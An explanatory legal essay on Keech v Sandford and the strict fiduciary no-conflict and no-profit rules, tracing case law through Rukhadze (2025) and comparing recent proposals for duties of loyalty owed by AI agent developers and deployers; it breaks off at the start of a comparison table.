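# Keech v Sandford's strict no-conflict rule and duties of loyalty for AI

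## What Keech v Sandford decided

In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, and the trustee then took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor found no fraud but still ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and its profits. Lawyers often trace to this case the strict duty of loyalty that English law now places on trustees, company directors and others who manage someone else's affairs. Recent proposals for loyal AI companies and AI agents borrow from the duties that grew out of it.

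A trust divides the ownership of property between a trustee, who holds the legal title and manages the property, and a beneficiary, who receives the benefit. A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, someone the law requires to act for the benefit of another person, called the principal. In 1726, disputes about trusts went to the Court of Chancery, where the Lord Chancellor applied the principles known as equity. Getzler (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in English Common Law*, describes Chancery's authority as a jurisdiction over conscience, with the administration of trusts at its centre.

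Two of Chancery's remedies come up throughout the subject. An account of profits requires a person to disclose what he has made and pay it over, so the amount depends on his gain rather than the principal's loss. A constructive trust is imposed by a court regardless of what the parties intended, and it requires the person with legal title to the property to treat it as belonging to someone else.

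### The market lease

White and Tudor reprint the law report in about a page of *A Selection of Leading Cases in Equity*, a Victorian collection, and note that lawyers sometimes called the case the Rumford Market Case. A person who held a lease of the profits of a market, meaning a right to its income, left the lease by will to a trustee to hold for an infant (in law, anyone under age). Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the infant's benefit.

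The landlord refused for a sensible reason. If a tenant fell behind with the rent, a landlord could normally levy distress (seize the tenant's goods), but that was not possible with a lease of nothing but market profits. The landlord would have had to rely entirely on the tenant's covenant, a formal promise enforceable in court, and an infant could not enter into one. There was "clear proof" of the refusal. The trustee then took a lease in his own name.

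The infant sued for the lease and an account of the profits, relying on the principle that whenever a trustee or an executor (the person who carries out a will) renews a lease, the renewal is for the beneficiary. The trustee's side accepted that principle but argued that it did not apply here, because the landlord had expressly refused to renew for the infant. The court therefore had to decide only whether a trustee may keep something that the beneficiary could not have had.

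### Lord King's reasons

Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, answered in a few sentences. He first argued that if a trustee could take the lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, "few trust estates would be renewed to cestui que use" (an old legal term for a beneficiary). This argument concerns how other trustees would act when future leases came up for renewal, and it would hold even if this trustee had behaved perfectly.

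King did not say that this trustee had committed fraud, but he said the trustee "should rather have let it run out" than have had the lease to himself. The trustee could therefore have acted properly by letting the lease lapse, though this would have been wasteful because neither he nor the infant would have had the market.

King admitted that this might seem hard, since the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". This was almost literally true, because anyone else could have leased the market and kept the proceeds. White and Tudor collect several decisions in which a stranger obtained a renewal and the old tenant had no claim against him. King nevertheless wanted the rule "strictly pursued, and not in the least relaxed", because the consequence of letting trustees take such leases was "very obvious".

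He never stated that consequence. Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, did so in a 2025 judgment quoted in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* (Wilde, 2025). A trustee who stood to gain from a refusal might engineer one, or might not try very hard to get the lease renewed for the trust. Getzler finds a second concern, about proof, in the 1726 judgment: a trustee can easily plead that he did no harm while hiding the evidence of how he got the profit. Later judges certainly reasoned that way, but the 1726 text supports the point about incentives much more directly than the point about evidence.

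King ordered the trustee to assign the lease to the infant and to account for the profits made since the renewal. He also ordered that the trustee be indemnified against the covenants in the lease, because the trustee had given those promises in his own name and the landlord could still hold him to them. The order therefore took away the trustee's gain and also lifted the burdens that came with it. King imposed no fine, and there is no mention of damages in the report.

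Two facts that might have saved the trustee made no difference. The first was that the court did not find fraud, which does not mean it found the trustee honest. The written pleadings survive, and Getzler reads them as suggesting that the landlord had business ventures with the trustee, had received favours from him, and had refused the infant corruptly. On that reading, the whole defence was perjured. *The Remedial Principle of Keech v. Sandford Reconsidered* (Hicks, 2010) is more cautious about the same pleadings, since a payment that looks suspicious may have had an innocent explanation. Hicks also doubts that King looked into whether there was fraud. The answer could not have changed the result, and Chancery preferred, where possible, to decide cases without judging a defendant's character. King's remark about fraud is best read as a refusal to go into the question.

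The landlord had refused to renew the lease for the infant. If that refusal was genuine, the infant lost nothing when the trustee took the lease for himself, and a claim measured by loss would have been worth nothing. Instead, the infant received a lease that the landlord would not have granted him and that would not have existed if the trustee had let the old one expire, as King said he should have. The rule can therefore give the beneficiary a windfall, as it did in Keech.

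### How new the rule was

Getzler calls the decision a sharp break with a more permissive body of law, and points to a 1718 ruling by King's predecessor, Lord Macclesfield. Macclesfield had held that an executor or trustee who invested the money he held and made a considerable gain could keep all of the gain, because he would have had to bear any loss. *Keech* does look like a reversal when compared with that ruling.

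On renewed leases, though, *Keech* broke with little earlier law. The defendant conceded the general principle, which no competent lawyer would have done with a good precedent in his client's favour. White and Tudor cite two earlier cases for the same rule, *Walley v Walley* and *Holt v Holt*, and think *Holt* is the oldest on the subject. Hicks dates *Walley* to 1687 and *Holt* to 1670. The principle was therefore more than fifty years old when King applied it, and his contribution was to refuse an exception to it.

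Landlords' practice helps to explain why everyone accepted the principle. Statutes limited the length of the leases that church bodies and some other institutions could grant, and, as Hicks describes, a custom grew up of renewing them. The sitting tenant had no right to a renewal but in practice was given priority. Private landlords were under no such limits, but they also usually renewed when a tenant asked. A renewed lease therefore seemed to grow out of the old one, and a court that gave it to the beneficiary was protecting an expectation the trust already had. That expectation doesn't explain the judgment in *Keech* very well, although it makes the case seem more about property than about loyalty. The landlord had refused to renew the lease for the beneficiary, so the expectation had already failed, and King's stated reason was how trustees would behave.

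The decision also did not end the permissive rule on investments. Courts recognised it again in 1740 and 1743, according to Hicks, and Lord Chancellors condemned it only towards the end of the century. The idea of removing a temptation in advance was much older than 1726. Getzler quotes a legal treatise of the late twelfth century under which nobody who might claim an heir's inheritance could be the heir's guardian. A statute of 1267 then required the guardians of heirs to farmland to account for the profits, less their reasonable expenses. The decision therefore broke sharply with Macclesfield's ruling, but less sharply with the law as a whole.

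Another, more dramatic explanation is the Chancery scandal that preceded the case. Shares in the South Sea Company collapsed in 1720. Macclesfield had let Chancery officials speculate with money that the court was holding for other people, and the officials lost it, including the fortune of a mentally ill duchess. The House of Lords tried him, and he went to prison and had to repay the money himself. King replaced him as Chancellor. Getzler suggests that the scandal "may have helped provide the impetus" for dropping the rule that let trustees enrich themselves. The timing fits, and a Chancellor who followed a disgraced one had good reason to be strict. But the law report never mentions the scandal, and Macclesfield's own rule survived into the 1740s, which counts against any deliberate attempt to abolish it.

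For decades courts seldom cited *Keech*, and then mostly in disputes about leases, where they applied its rule broadly. White and Tudor list cases applying it to business partners who renewed the firm's lease for themselves, and to people with only a lifetime interest in a lease. In one Irish case a widow was administering the estate of her husband, who had rented his holding from year to year. The landlord ended the tenancy and then let her stay on at the same rent. By custom on the landlord's estate, a widow took over such a holding if she was a desirable tenant. The judge found no fraud but still held that her new tenancy belonged to all of her husband's next of kin.

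The rule also had limits. In *Rawe v Chichester* a man left his leased property to his executrix for her lifetime and then to others, wrongly believing that his lease included a certain piece of land. She later leased that land for herself, and the court let her keep the lease because the land had never been part of the property she held for anyone else.

According to Hicks, the first attempt to draw a general rule for fiduciaries from *Keech* came only in 1795, when the House of Lords decided *York Buildings v Mackenzie*. A solicitor acting in the sale of an insolvent company's land had bought some of it himself and developed it at great profit over several years, and he had to give up the land.

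### Two rules and the way out

Modern lawyers explain *Keech* as a case about a conflict between duty and self-interest, but, as Wilde points out, that expression does not appear in the judgment and came into use about a century later. The best-known statement of the modern position is Lord Herschell's in the House of Lords in *Bray v Ford* (1896), a libel case brought by a solicitor and governor of a charitable college who had charged for his legal work at a profit. Herschell said that a fiduciary may not make a profit from his position "unless otherwise expressly provided", and may not put himself where his interest and his duty conflict.

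The second of these, the no-conflict rule, bars a fiduciary from taking a position in which personal interest conflicts or could conflict with duty, unless the principal gives informed consent. Wilde illustrates it with *Aberdeen Railway v Blaikie Brothers*, where a railway company had agreed to buy iron chairs (the fittings that hold rails in place) from a firm in which its chairman was a partner. He had a duty to get the company the lowest price, although as a partner he wanted the highest. The firm could not enforce the contract. Courts usually remedy a breach of this rule by setting the transaction aside.

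Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must hand over any gain made from the position, again unless the principal gives informed consent. The usual remedies for breaking this rule are the two from *Keech*, an account of profits and a constructive trust. The trustee in *Keech* broke both this rule and the no-conflict rule. He had an interest in the request for renewal failing while he was supposed to be seeking it for the infant, and when it failed he made a gain through the trust.

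It is still unsettled whether these are two separate rules. In 2014 the Supreme Court described the ban on profits as part of the wider rule against conflicts, but Wilde shows that the leading textbooks disagree about whether a fiduciary would have to give up a profit made without any conflict. In most cases the answer does not affect the outcome, because a fiduciary who has made a secret profit has nearly always had a conflict as well.

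Herschell thought the rule rested on expediency rather than morality. "Human nature being what it is", a person in such a position is in danger of being swayed by interest, so the courts had found it expedient to lay down a positive rule. He accepted that people might often depart from it without doing anything wrong, and even that beneficiaries might sometimes do better with a paid trustee than with a stranger. Herschell gave fuller reasons for King's position, and they explain why a court can apply the rule without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The House of Lords upheld the rule in *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* and *Boardman v Phipps*, and the UK Supreme Court declined to soften it in *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025).

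Both rules concern loyalty, not competence. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew*, quoted by Wilde, Lord Justice Millett said that a servant who loyally does his incompetent best is not guilty of a breach of fiduciary duty. Such a servant may be liable for carelessness, but under other rules.

The exception to both prohibitions is informed consent, which the principal gives by agreeing after full disclosure of the conflict and the gain. Disclosure without agreement is not enough, and under the 2014 judgment published by The National Archives, consent is effective only after "full disclosure". The circumstances in which a fiduciary obtains consent also matter. Getzler recounts that in 1740 Lord Hardwicke forbade trustees to negotiate with a beneficiary over payment for their work, because they had used their hold over the trust to extract terms when the beneficiary was at his most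 vulnerable.

Consent was of little use to the trustee in *Keech*. The infant could not bind himself by a covenant, so he could not release the trustee from his duty either. The report mentions no clause in the will that allowed the trustee to profit. The landlord's willingness to deal with the trustee did not help, because the trustee did not owe his duty of loyalty to the landlord.

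## Why the rule ignores good faith, and whether it should

A prophylactic rule forbids a whole class of conduct in order to prevent wrongs that are hard to detect case by case. The no-conflict and no-profit rules are prophylactic when courts apply them regardless of good faith or loss to the principal, and together they are called here the strict rule. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Fiduciaries face temptation, because they control something valuable that they are supposed to use for someone else.
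2. They also control most of the evidence about what they did and why.
3. A court that asks whether a particular fiduciary meant well, or did any harm, will therefore miss a good deal of disloyalty.
4. A broad ban costs little, because a fiduciary with an honest proposal can ask for the principal's informed consent.

If all four hold, a court does better to take every unauthorised gain than to sort honest fiduciaries from dishonest ones. It can take the gain without calling the fiduciary dishonest, as Lord King did in *Keech*.

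Few people dispute that conflicts of interest are tempting. Langbein (2005) accepts this even while attacking American trust law's strict rule in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*. He rejects only the stronger claim, made in a leading treatise, that nobody can act fairly for himself and for a beneficiary in the same transaction. A dentist who recommends a gold crown will profit from fitting it, and patients mostly rely on dentists anyway. Such reliance on experts is sometimes misplaced. In 1992, undercover investigators found evidence that Sears car-repair centres were selling customers repairs they didn't need. The strict rule's premise is consistent with both examples, because it requires only that some fiduciaries will give in to temptation and that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

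The premise about evidence was much stronger when the rule took shape. Langbein describes how Chancery witnesses in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries gave written answers to questions from lawyers who didn't know what they would say, and nobody cross-examined them in court. In 1803 Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, despaired of any court finding the truth in most such cases. Langbein calls the result "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery suit. Modern courts can order parties to hand over documents and can hear cross-examination, professional trustees keep detailed records, and trustees must tell beneficiaries much more than before. Langbein admits that records will not catch every irregularity and that amateur trustees have improved less.

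Records can also leave out the fact that reveals a conflict. Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, describes *In re Anneke*, a Minnesota case in which a trust company bought bonds at slightly below face value and sold them at face value to a trust it managed. It reported on the investments twice a year, but nothing it sent made clear that the seller, which had a different name, was essentially its own business. The beneficiaries objected about 22 years after the trust began.

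Langbein also doubts the logic of the third premise. Because some trustees might hide their wrongdoing, courts refuse to examine the conduct of trustees who have hidden nothing. But successful concealment looks the same as an honest record, so a court may not be able to tell the two kinds of trustee apart. It can when outsiders have tested the transaction. Langbein imagines a trustee who sends a trust's Monet to auction at Sotheby's and makes the highest bid himself. The strict rule lets the beneficiary undo the sale, on the theory that the trustee might have disparaged the painting to other buyers, although the world's museums and dealers would probably have ignored him. Langbein accepts that an executor who wants to buy a farm from the estate is different, because he has a reason not to search the county for rival bidders. It is very hard to prove that someone tried less hard than he could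 have, and the trustee's request for a new lease in *Keech* raised the same problem.

Courts examine the merits when a beneficiary accuses a trustee of carelessness. Langbein asks why they should treat disloyalty differently when the beneficiary is just as badly placed to watch for both. One answer is that a careless trustee usually gains nothing from the carelessness, and so has less reason to plan the wrong or cover it up.

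The premise about consent is the weakest of the four, because consent requires time and someone able to give it. An American court can approve a conflicted transaction in advance and appoint a person to speak for a beneficiary who is unborn or incapacitated, but this involves expense, delay and publicity. In *In re Will of Gleeson*, an Illinois case from 1955, a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, who had rented the farmland from her for two years, renewed the lease to himself for another year, arguing that good tenants were hard to find at short notice. He told two of the beneficiaries beforehand, and the trust lost nothing. The court still gave the trust his profit on the crop. The ban is expensive in a case like this, because the trustee's safe course was to leave the land unused.

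### What the fiduciary expects to keep

An invented example shows how much a good-faith defence could change a fiduciary's incentives. A fiduciary secretly gains 100. The principal has a 60% chance of proving that the gain came from the fiduciary's position and, if that is proved, a 30% chance of proving bad faith.

Under the strict rule, the fiduciary must hand over the 100 with probability 0.6, so expects to keep 100 − (0.6 × 100) = 40. If the principal must also prove bad faith, that probability falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the fiduciary expects to keep 82.

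The strict rule therefore cuts the expected reward by about half but doesn't remove it. A fiduciary who loses in court only gives back the gain, so taking it has a positive expected reward whenever detection is less than certain. To bring the expected reward down to zero, a court would have to order a payment of about 167 (100 ÷ 0.6) under the strict rule, or about 556 (100 ÷ 0.18) under the bad-faith rule.

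English judges generally refuse to take more than the fiduciary gained. In the 2025 case discussed below, Lord Leggatt said that punishment was not a proper aim of equity, and asked why, if it were, a court should not take three times the profit. However, courts have sometimes also taken away a disloyal fiduciary's agreed pay, in a line of cases that Wilde calls "confused and unprincipled". The example also leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation, which add some deterrence.

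Suppose the fiduciary can also ask to keep part of the gain, and the principal would agree to half. Under the strict rule, the fiduciary gets 50 by asking and expects 40 by keeping quiet, so even a wholly selfish fiduciary should ask. Under the bad-faith rule, the fiduciary expects 82 by keeping quiet and would lose money by asking. The strict rule can therefore work even though disloyalty is still profitable, as long as disclosure is more profitable. It stops working if detection becomes too unlikely. If the principal can prove the source of the gain only four times in ten, keeping quiet is worth 60 and the selfish fiduciary no longer asks.

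### Honest fiduciaries who had to pay

In *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942), the House of Lords applied the rule to directors who had done nothing dishonest. Regal owned a cinema in Hastings and wanted to lease two more through a new subsidiary. The landlord required either personal guarantees from the directors or £5,000 of paid-up share capital in the subsidiary. The directors decided that Regal could afford only £2,000, so they and some others bought the rest of the shares. Soon afterwards the shareholders sold both companies, and the directors made a profit. Regal, under its new owners, sued the former directors. The House of Lords accepted that they had acted in good faith but ordered them to hand over the profit, because they had got the shares through their position.

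The buyers in effect recovered part of a price they had freely agreed to pay, as plain a windfall as the infant's lease in *Keech*. Yet the directors had decided for themselves how much Regal could afford, and a conflict can distort that kind of judgment. They could also have avoided liability easily, since a vote of Regal's shareholders would have protected them, as Lord Russell, one of the judges, pointed out.

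*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is harder to defend. In Langbein's account, a trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. Boardman, a solicitor, and another man, both acting as agents for the trust, planned to reorganise the company and sell off part of it. They needed more shares to do this, but the trust declined to buy them. The two men bought the shares with their own money, using information they had acquired while representing the trust. The plan made a profit for every shareholder, including the trust, but the House of Lords ordered the two men to hand over the profit on their own shares.

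Wilde lists what the decision made irrelevant to liability: the fiduciary's good faith, the absence of any loss, a benefit to the principal, and the fiduciary's own investment and work. Langbein argues that the court unjustly enriched the trust by giving it a gain that the two men had earned on their own property while also making the trust richer. They had told at least some of the trustees or beneficiaries what they were doing, but had not obtained informed consent. The best defence of the result is that other agents might persuade a trust to turn down an investment they want for themselves, though this concern about future cases is little comfort to the men who lost this one.

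The House of Lords softened the result by approving generous payment for Boardman's professional work. Lawyers call this an equitable allowance, meaning that a court lets the fiduciary keep part of the profit in recognition of work and skill. Courts have discretion over whether to grant one and how large to make it. Whayman (2017), in *Equitable Allowances or Restitutionary Measures for Dishonest Assistance and Knowing Receipt*, describes the traditional allowance as parsimonious. One reason to be sparing is that an allowance can make keeping quiet more profitable than asking. In the invented example, a guaranteed allowance of 25 would raise the value of keeping quiet from 40 to 55, above the 50 available by asking.

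### Langbein's defence and Leslie's reply

American trust lawyers call their version of the strict rule the "no further inquiry" rule. Once a beneficiary shows that the trustee had a personal interest in a transaction, the beneficiary can cancel it, and the court does not ask whether it was fair. Langbein wants to let the trustee defend the transaction by proving that he entered it prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.

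This changes the rule much less than the bad-faith rule in the example would, because the burden of proof would lie on the trustee. Langbein would also expect the trustee to disclose the material facts in advance. If the trustee could sensibly have asked a court for approval first but did not, he would pay the reasonable legal costs of a beneficiary who challenged him.

*In re Kilmer's Will*, a New York case from 1946, is Langbein's most persuasive example. Executors had to sell a commercial property to pay taxes, and an investor offered more than its appraised value. One executor, Ely, thought the retailer Woolworth would pay even more. The others agreed to wait only if Ely promised to buy the property himself at the investor's price if both buyers withdrew. Both did, and Ely had to buy it. Years later some of the beneficiaries had the sale set aside, although the judge had no doubt that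 the price was fair and that everyone had acted in good faith. The judge feared that upholding the sale would give less honest executors a blueprint. Langbein thinks such a plot wholly improbable, and it would certainly be hard to carry out, since it would work only if both buyers withdrew.

Langbein's other main argument comes from company law. American courts once let a company cancel any contract with one of its directors, but later abandoned that rule. A director with a conflict now discloses it, and the directors without one decide whether to approve the transaction, which they must test for fairness.

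Leslie thinks trusts are too different from companies for this to work. A shareholder who distrusts the directors can sell the shares, and the stock market puts some pressure on managers. A beneficiary may be a child, often depends on the trust for income, and cannot leave. Many trusts also have only one trustee, as Langbein acknowledges, so no co-trustee without a conflict can approve the deal. Leslie adds that a flat ban supports a social norm against self-dealing, and that more trustees will try it if they learn they can argue about whether it was fair.

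Leslie's answer to *Kilmer* and *Gleeson* is that a trustee can get advance approval from a court or the beneficiaries. On this view, Langbein has not shown that the rule significantly deters good transactions, and has not counted the bad ones that a softer rule would encourage. Leslie developed the reply in a separate article the same year, *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule*.

Reported cases cannot settle this, because they do not show how many good deals trustees avoided or how many bad ones they hid. Langbein's argument is stronger where an outsider set the price, as at Sotheby's or in *Kilmer*, while Leslie's is stronger where the outcome depended on how hard the trustee tried, as much of a trustee's work does.

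American legislatures have moved some way towards Langbein's view. Leslie reports that by 2005 most states let trustees invest trust money in funds run by the trustee or a related company. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for people who manage another person's affairs, goes further. Under the Act, as quoted by JD Supra, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits".

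### Rukhadze v Recovery Partners

In March 2025, in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*, the UK Supreme Court declined to relax the English rule. The claimants, a British Virgin Islands company and an English partnership, were helping the family of a dead billionaire recover his assets and were still negotiating a contract for the work. Three men held senior positions with the claimants and owed them fiduciary duties. Wilde recounts how the men fell out with the claimants, disparaged them to the family and prepared to take over the business. They then resigned, signed their own contract with the family and used confidential information from their old jobs.

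The trial judge ordered the three to pay $134 million, which according to Wilde was their net profit less a 25% equitable allowance. That implies a profit of about $179 million, although Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) puts it at around $170 million. On either figure, the allowance let men who had acted in bad faith keep more than $40 million.

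They had acted in bad faith, so a defence for honest fiduciaries would not have helped them. They asked instead for a but-for test, under which a fiduciary would keep any profit he would have made without the breach of duty. Their main argument was that they could have resigned earlier, before doing anything disloyal, and still have won the family's business. Failing that, they argued that they should keep half, because the trial judge had found that the two sides would most likely have agreed to share the profits equally without the breach.

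All seven justices dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that a profit made from a fiduciary position belongs to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes it. The duty to account for it is part of being a fiduciary and exists even without any other breach. Lord Burrows, who disagreed with this view, compared the duty to a debt, where the money is owed and a court need not ask what would have happened otherwise.

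Lord Briggs's practical reason was deterrence. He thought that, apart from loyalty itself, fiduciaries avoided conflicts mainly because they were almost certain to have to hand over the profit. They had a simple duty to avoid conflicts unless they had consent, and a but-for test would instead invite them to argue afterwards that consent would have been given. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he answered the other complaints by saying that the equitable allowance already dealt with excessive harshness, that nobody had shown the rule was out of step with modern business, and that neither foreign courts nor scholars agreed on a replacement.

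Lord Briggs required some link between the position and the profit. A court should ask whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or another advantage that came with the position, or to something the fiduciary did in office that the no-conflict rule required him to avoid. The court decides this on what happened, without considering what might have happened otherwise.

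The other three justices reached the same result by different routes:

- **Lord Leggatt** thought that the name "profit rule" was misleading. A fiduciary must not use the principal's property, information or opportunities for his own benefit, and an account of profits is a remedy for doing so. He believed that the law already contains a but-for test and that these men failed it. The proper comparison was with a world in which they resigned and left the opportunity alone, and in that world they would have earned nothing from it.
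- **Lord Burrows** also treated the account as a remedy for a wrong. He held that the test of causation does not take in profits that the fiduciary might have made lawfully by another route, and that principle and policy justified *Regal* and *Boardman*.
- **Lady Rose** thought the men's real complaint was that their formal roles, which had been chosen for tax or similar reasons, did not match how the business actually worked. Parliament had codified directors' duties in the Companies Act 2006, and any change with such wide effects was a matter for Parliament.

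The case settles that *Regal* and *Boardman* still stand in English law. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) describes the liability as strict, so a fiduciary is liable even if the principal would have made the same profit, or would have let the fiduciary keep some of it if asked. Resigning does not remove the liability if the profit came out of the old relationship.

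Less is settled about how close the link between position and profit must be. Wilde calls Lord Briggs's test "shape-shifting", and Gatehouse Chambers' *Supreme Court revisits a trustee’s duty to account for unauthorised profits* (2025) suggests the court may have widened the duty without meaning to. The justices also disagreed about the duty to account. Four of the seven held that it exists in its own right, whether or not the fiduciary has broken the rule against conflicts, while Lords Leggatt and Burrows saw an account of profits as a remedy for a wrong.

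Wilde's more serious criticism is that the majority answered the wrong question. A fiduciary has a weak excuse if he says only that he could have made the profit honestly, by some course he never took. But if he can prove that he probably would have received half of it had he stayed loyal, he has an ordinary causation argument, which Wilde thinks should arguably have succeeded. Even then, the men would have lost about $90 million.

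Wilde is right that the two arguments differ and that the majority did not treat the second separately. But accepting the second argument would leave a selfish fiduciary no reason to ask, as the invented example shows. A fiduciary who asks gets 50. One who keeps quiet gets 100 if the principal cannot prove where the gain came from and, under Wilde's approach, still gets 50 if the principal can. Keeping quiet therefore yields 70 on average and never less than 50.

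## Who would owe loyalty to AI users, and how strict the proposals are

In *Keech*, one man owed the duty, asked for the lease and took the profit. With an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, these roles are divided. The software does the task, but any fee its choices earn goes to a company. The developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers it to users as a service may be different companies or the same one.

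*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li, 2024) would put the duty on the software, assigning fiduciary responsibilities to AI systems capable of human-like decisions, such as AI board members and robotic advisers. Most other legal proposals would put it on the companies, mainly because nobody could enforce a duty against software. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds that the law keeps human agents loyal by threatening their income, reputation and freedom, none of which software has. An account of profits would also be useless against software, because it makes no gain.

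### From information fiduciaries to AI fiduciaries

The idea that technology companies owe their users loyalty is older than AI agents. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar writing on TeachPrivacy, traces it to Ian Kerr, who noted in 2001 that some online services' relationships with their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, popularized the idea in the mid-2010s as "information fiduciaries". He argued that companies holding so much personal data should owe users duties like those of a financial adviser.

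Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in 2019. Directors of an American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if a social network makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, its directors cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also feared that the fiduciary label would crowd out stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

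Andrew Tuch replied that directors must serve shareholders within the law, even when breaking it would be more profitable. If the law made a company its users' fiduciary, obeying that duty would be part of the directors' job. Banks and asset managers already owe duties to clients even though shareholders own them. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly point out that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients sometimes override duties to shareholders.

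Tuch makes the stronger legal argument, but Khan and Pozen's commercial point still holds. A company funded by subscriptions could follow the no-conflict rule fairly easily, because its users have agreed to the fee, whereas one funded by advertising would need its users' informed consent or a different business model.

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues extended the idea from companies' use of data to the design of AI systems. They called it "AI loyalty" and treated a system as loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make them transparent and put users first. This standard is less strict than *Keech* because it makes loyalty a matter of degree and gives designers some credit for disclosure alone.

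Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, comes much closer to the old rules. Boine lists the no-conflict and no-profit rules as parts of loyalty, and describes the no-profit rule as a ban on keeping profits from "a conflicted transaction". That wording makes the no-profit rule depend on a conflict, a view that some of the English textbooks accept and others reject. Boine would apply the duty to companies that put AI systems on the market, such as OpenAI, and to companies that use them on people, such as X when its algorithm chooses which posts users see.

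Boine also borrows an example of disloyalty without injury from the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out from its data which customers were pregnant, and found that they disliked coupons that revealed this. It then hid those coupons among irrelevant ones, for things like wine glasses, so that the customers would use them. A duty of loyalty would cover this, but a duty of care would not, because it concerns injury.

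No AI proposal appears to rely on *Keech* by name. Neither the Stanford brief nor the draft bill that Senator Mark Warner published in June 2026 mentions the case. The rules have reached the AI literature through modern American sources. Boine takes the no-profit rule from a handbook chapter by Andrew Gold. Cheong and colleagues take their ban on personal profit from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on the law and economics of agency.

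Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, also start from agency law, but they come close to the result in *Keech*. They write that an agent "cannot profit" from actions taken under its authority, and they count it as harm when the user does not receive all the benefit of the agent's work. On that definition, almost any unauthorised gain harms the user, so a requirement to prove harm would exclude very few claims.

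### Three current proposals

Marks (2026) thinks in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the case for information fiduciaries failed because digital platforms were the wrong target. The platforms had no defined purpose, and users delegated little to them and did not depend on them in the trusting way that fiduciary law requires. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that kind of trust.

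Marks would put the duty on the deployer. A court would ask how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how users relied on it. The system's own words can therefore create a duty for the deployer. The duty covers only what the system undertook to do, so the deployer of a medical chatbot does not take on every obligation of a doctor. Within that scope, loyalty would bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and the deployer could not disclaim it in standard terms of service. Because Marks asks whether the system betrayed trust, and not only whether it caused harm, a kickback that cost the user nothing would probably still be a breach.

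Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose a duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers, but only when an agent they control acts with authority a user has delegated, and only within the scope of that delegation. They would start with sectors that already have fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance. Their proposal is strict about data but much less so about recommendations.

A company could use what it learns through the agent only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. The proposal compares this to the rule for lawyers, who commit a breach if they trade shares on information learned from a client, whether or not the client suffers. A company also could not steer users towards its own products or its partners' in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests". The operator of a shopping agent would be in breach if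 it studied users' purchases without their consent to plan its own products, even if no user lost anything. It could still steer the same users to those products as long as they were about as good as the alternatives.

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason for it is that a flat ban on steering would make it hard for a company to sell its own products through its agent. But the argument for a prophylactic rule applies at least as well to steering as to data because, as they point out, the user may never see the options that the agent rejected. They also argue that disclosure does not solve the problem, since a consumer needs time, skill and real alternatives to use it. Yet the loyalty they ask for is freedom from "undisclosed conflicts of interest", and disclosure of commercial relationships is the first obligation on their list.

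The most detailed legal text is a bill in Congress, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) published a discussion draft in June. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the bill (2026), Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no other sponsor listed, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

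The bill would let people send an agent of their choice to any online platform with more than 50 million American customers, on the same terms as if they went themselves. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Platforms' own agents would owe the same duties. Goodman explains in Tech Policy Press that if a shopper used Alexa, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the shopper's interests and not Amazon's.

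In a one-page summary, Senator Mark Warner's office describes agents under the bill as acting with "a duty of loyalty to their user". The June draft's main clause on self-interest is narrower. An agent may not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", so a breach requires both a benefit to the agent and harm to the user. But the draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software, which cannot benefit from anything. A court would probably read the clause to cover the company's benefit, though the text does not make this explicit. The company must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and it is liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations. A single disloyal act, like the trustee's in *Keech*, might therefore bring no penalty if the company had taken reasonable care.

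Other clauses are stricter. An agent may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and a user could reasonably expect that no seller is paying to influence the agent's choices. The user would not have to prove loss to establish a breach of that clause. The draft also bans the use of people's data for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users cannot waive these duties by any form of consent, so on this point the duties are stricter than the rule after *Keech*. Providers may still charge users a fee, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers expect the duties to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees.

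| | Strict rule after *Keech* | Marks | Genasci Smith and colleagues | Senator Mark Warner's office, June draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
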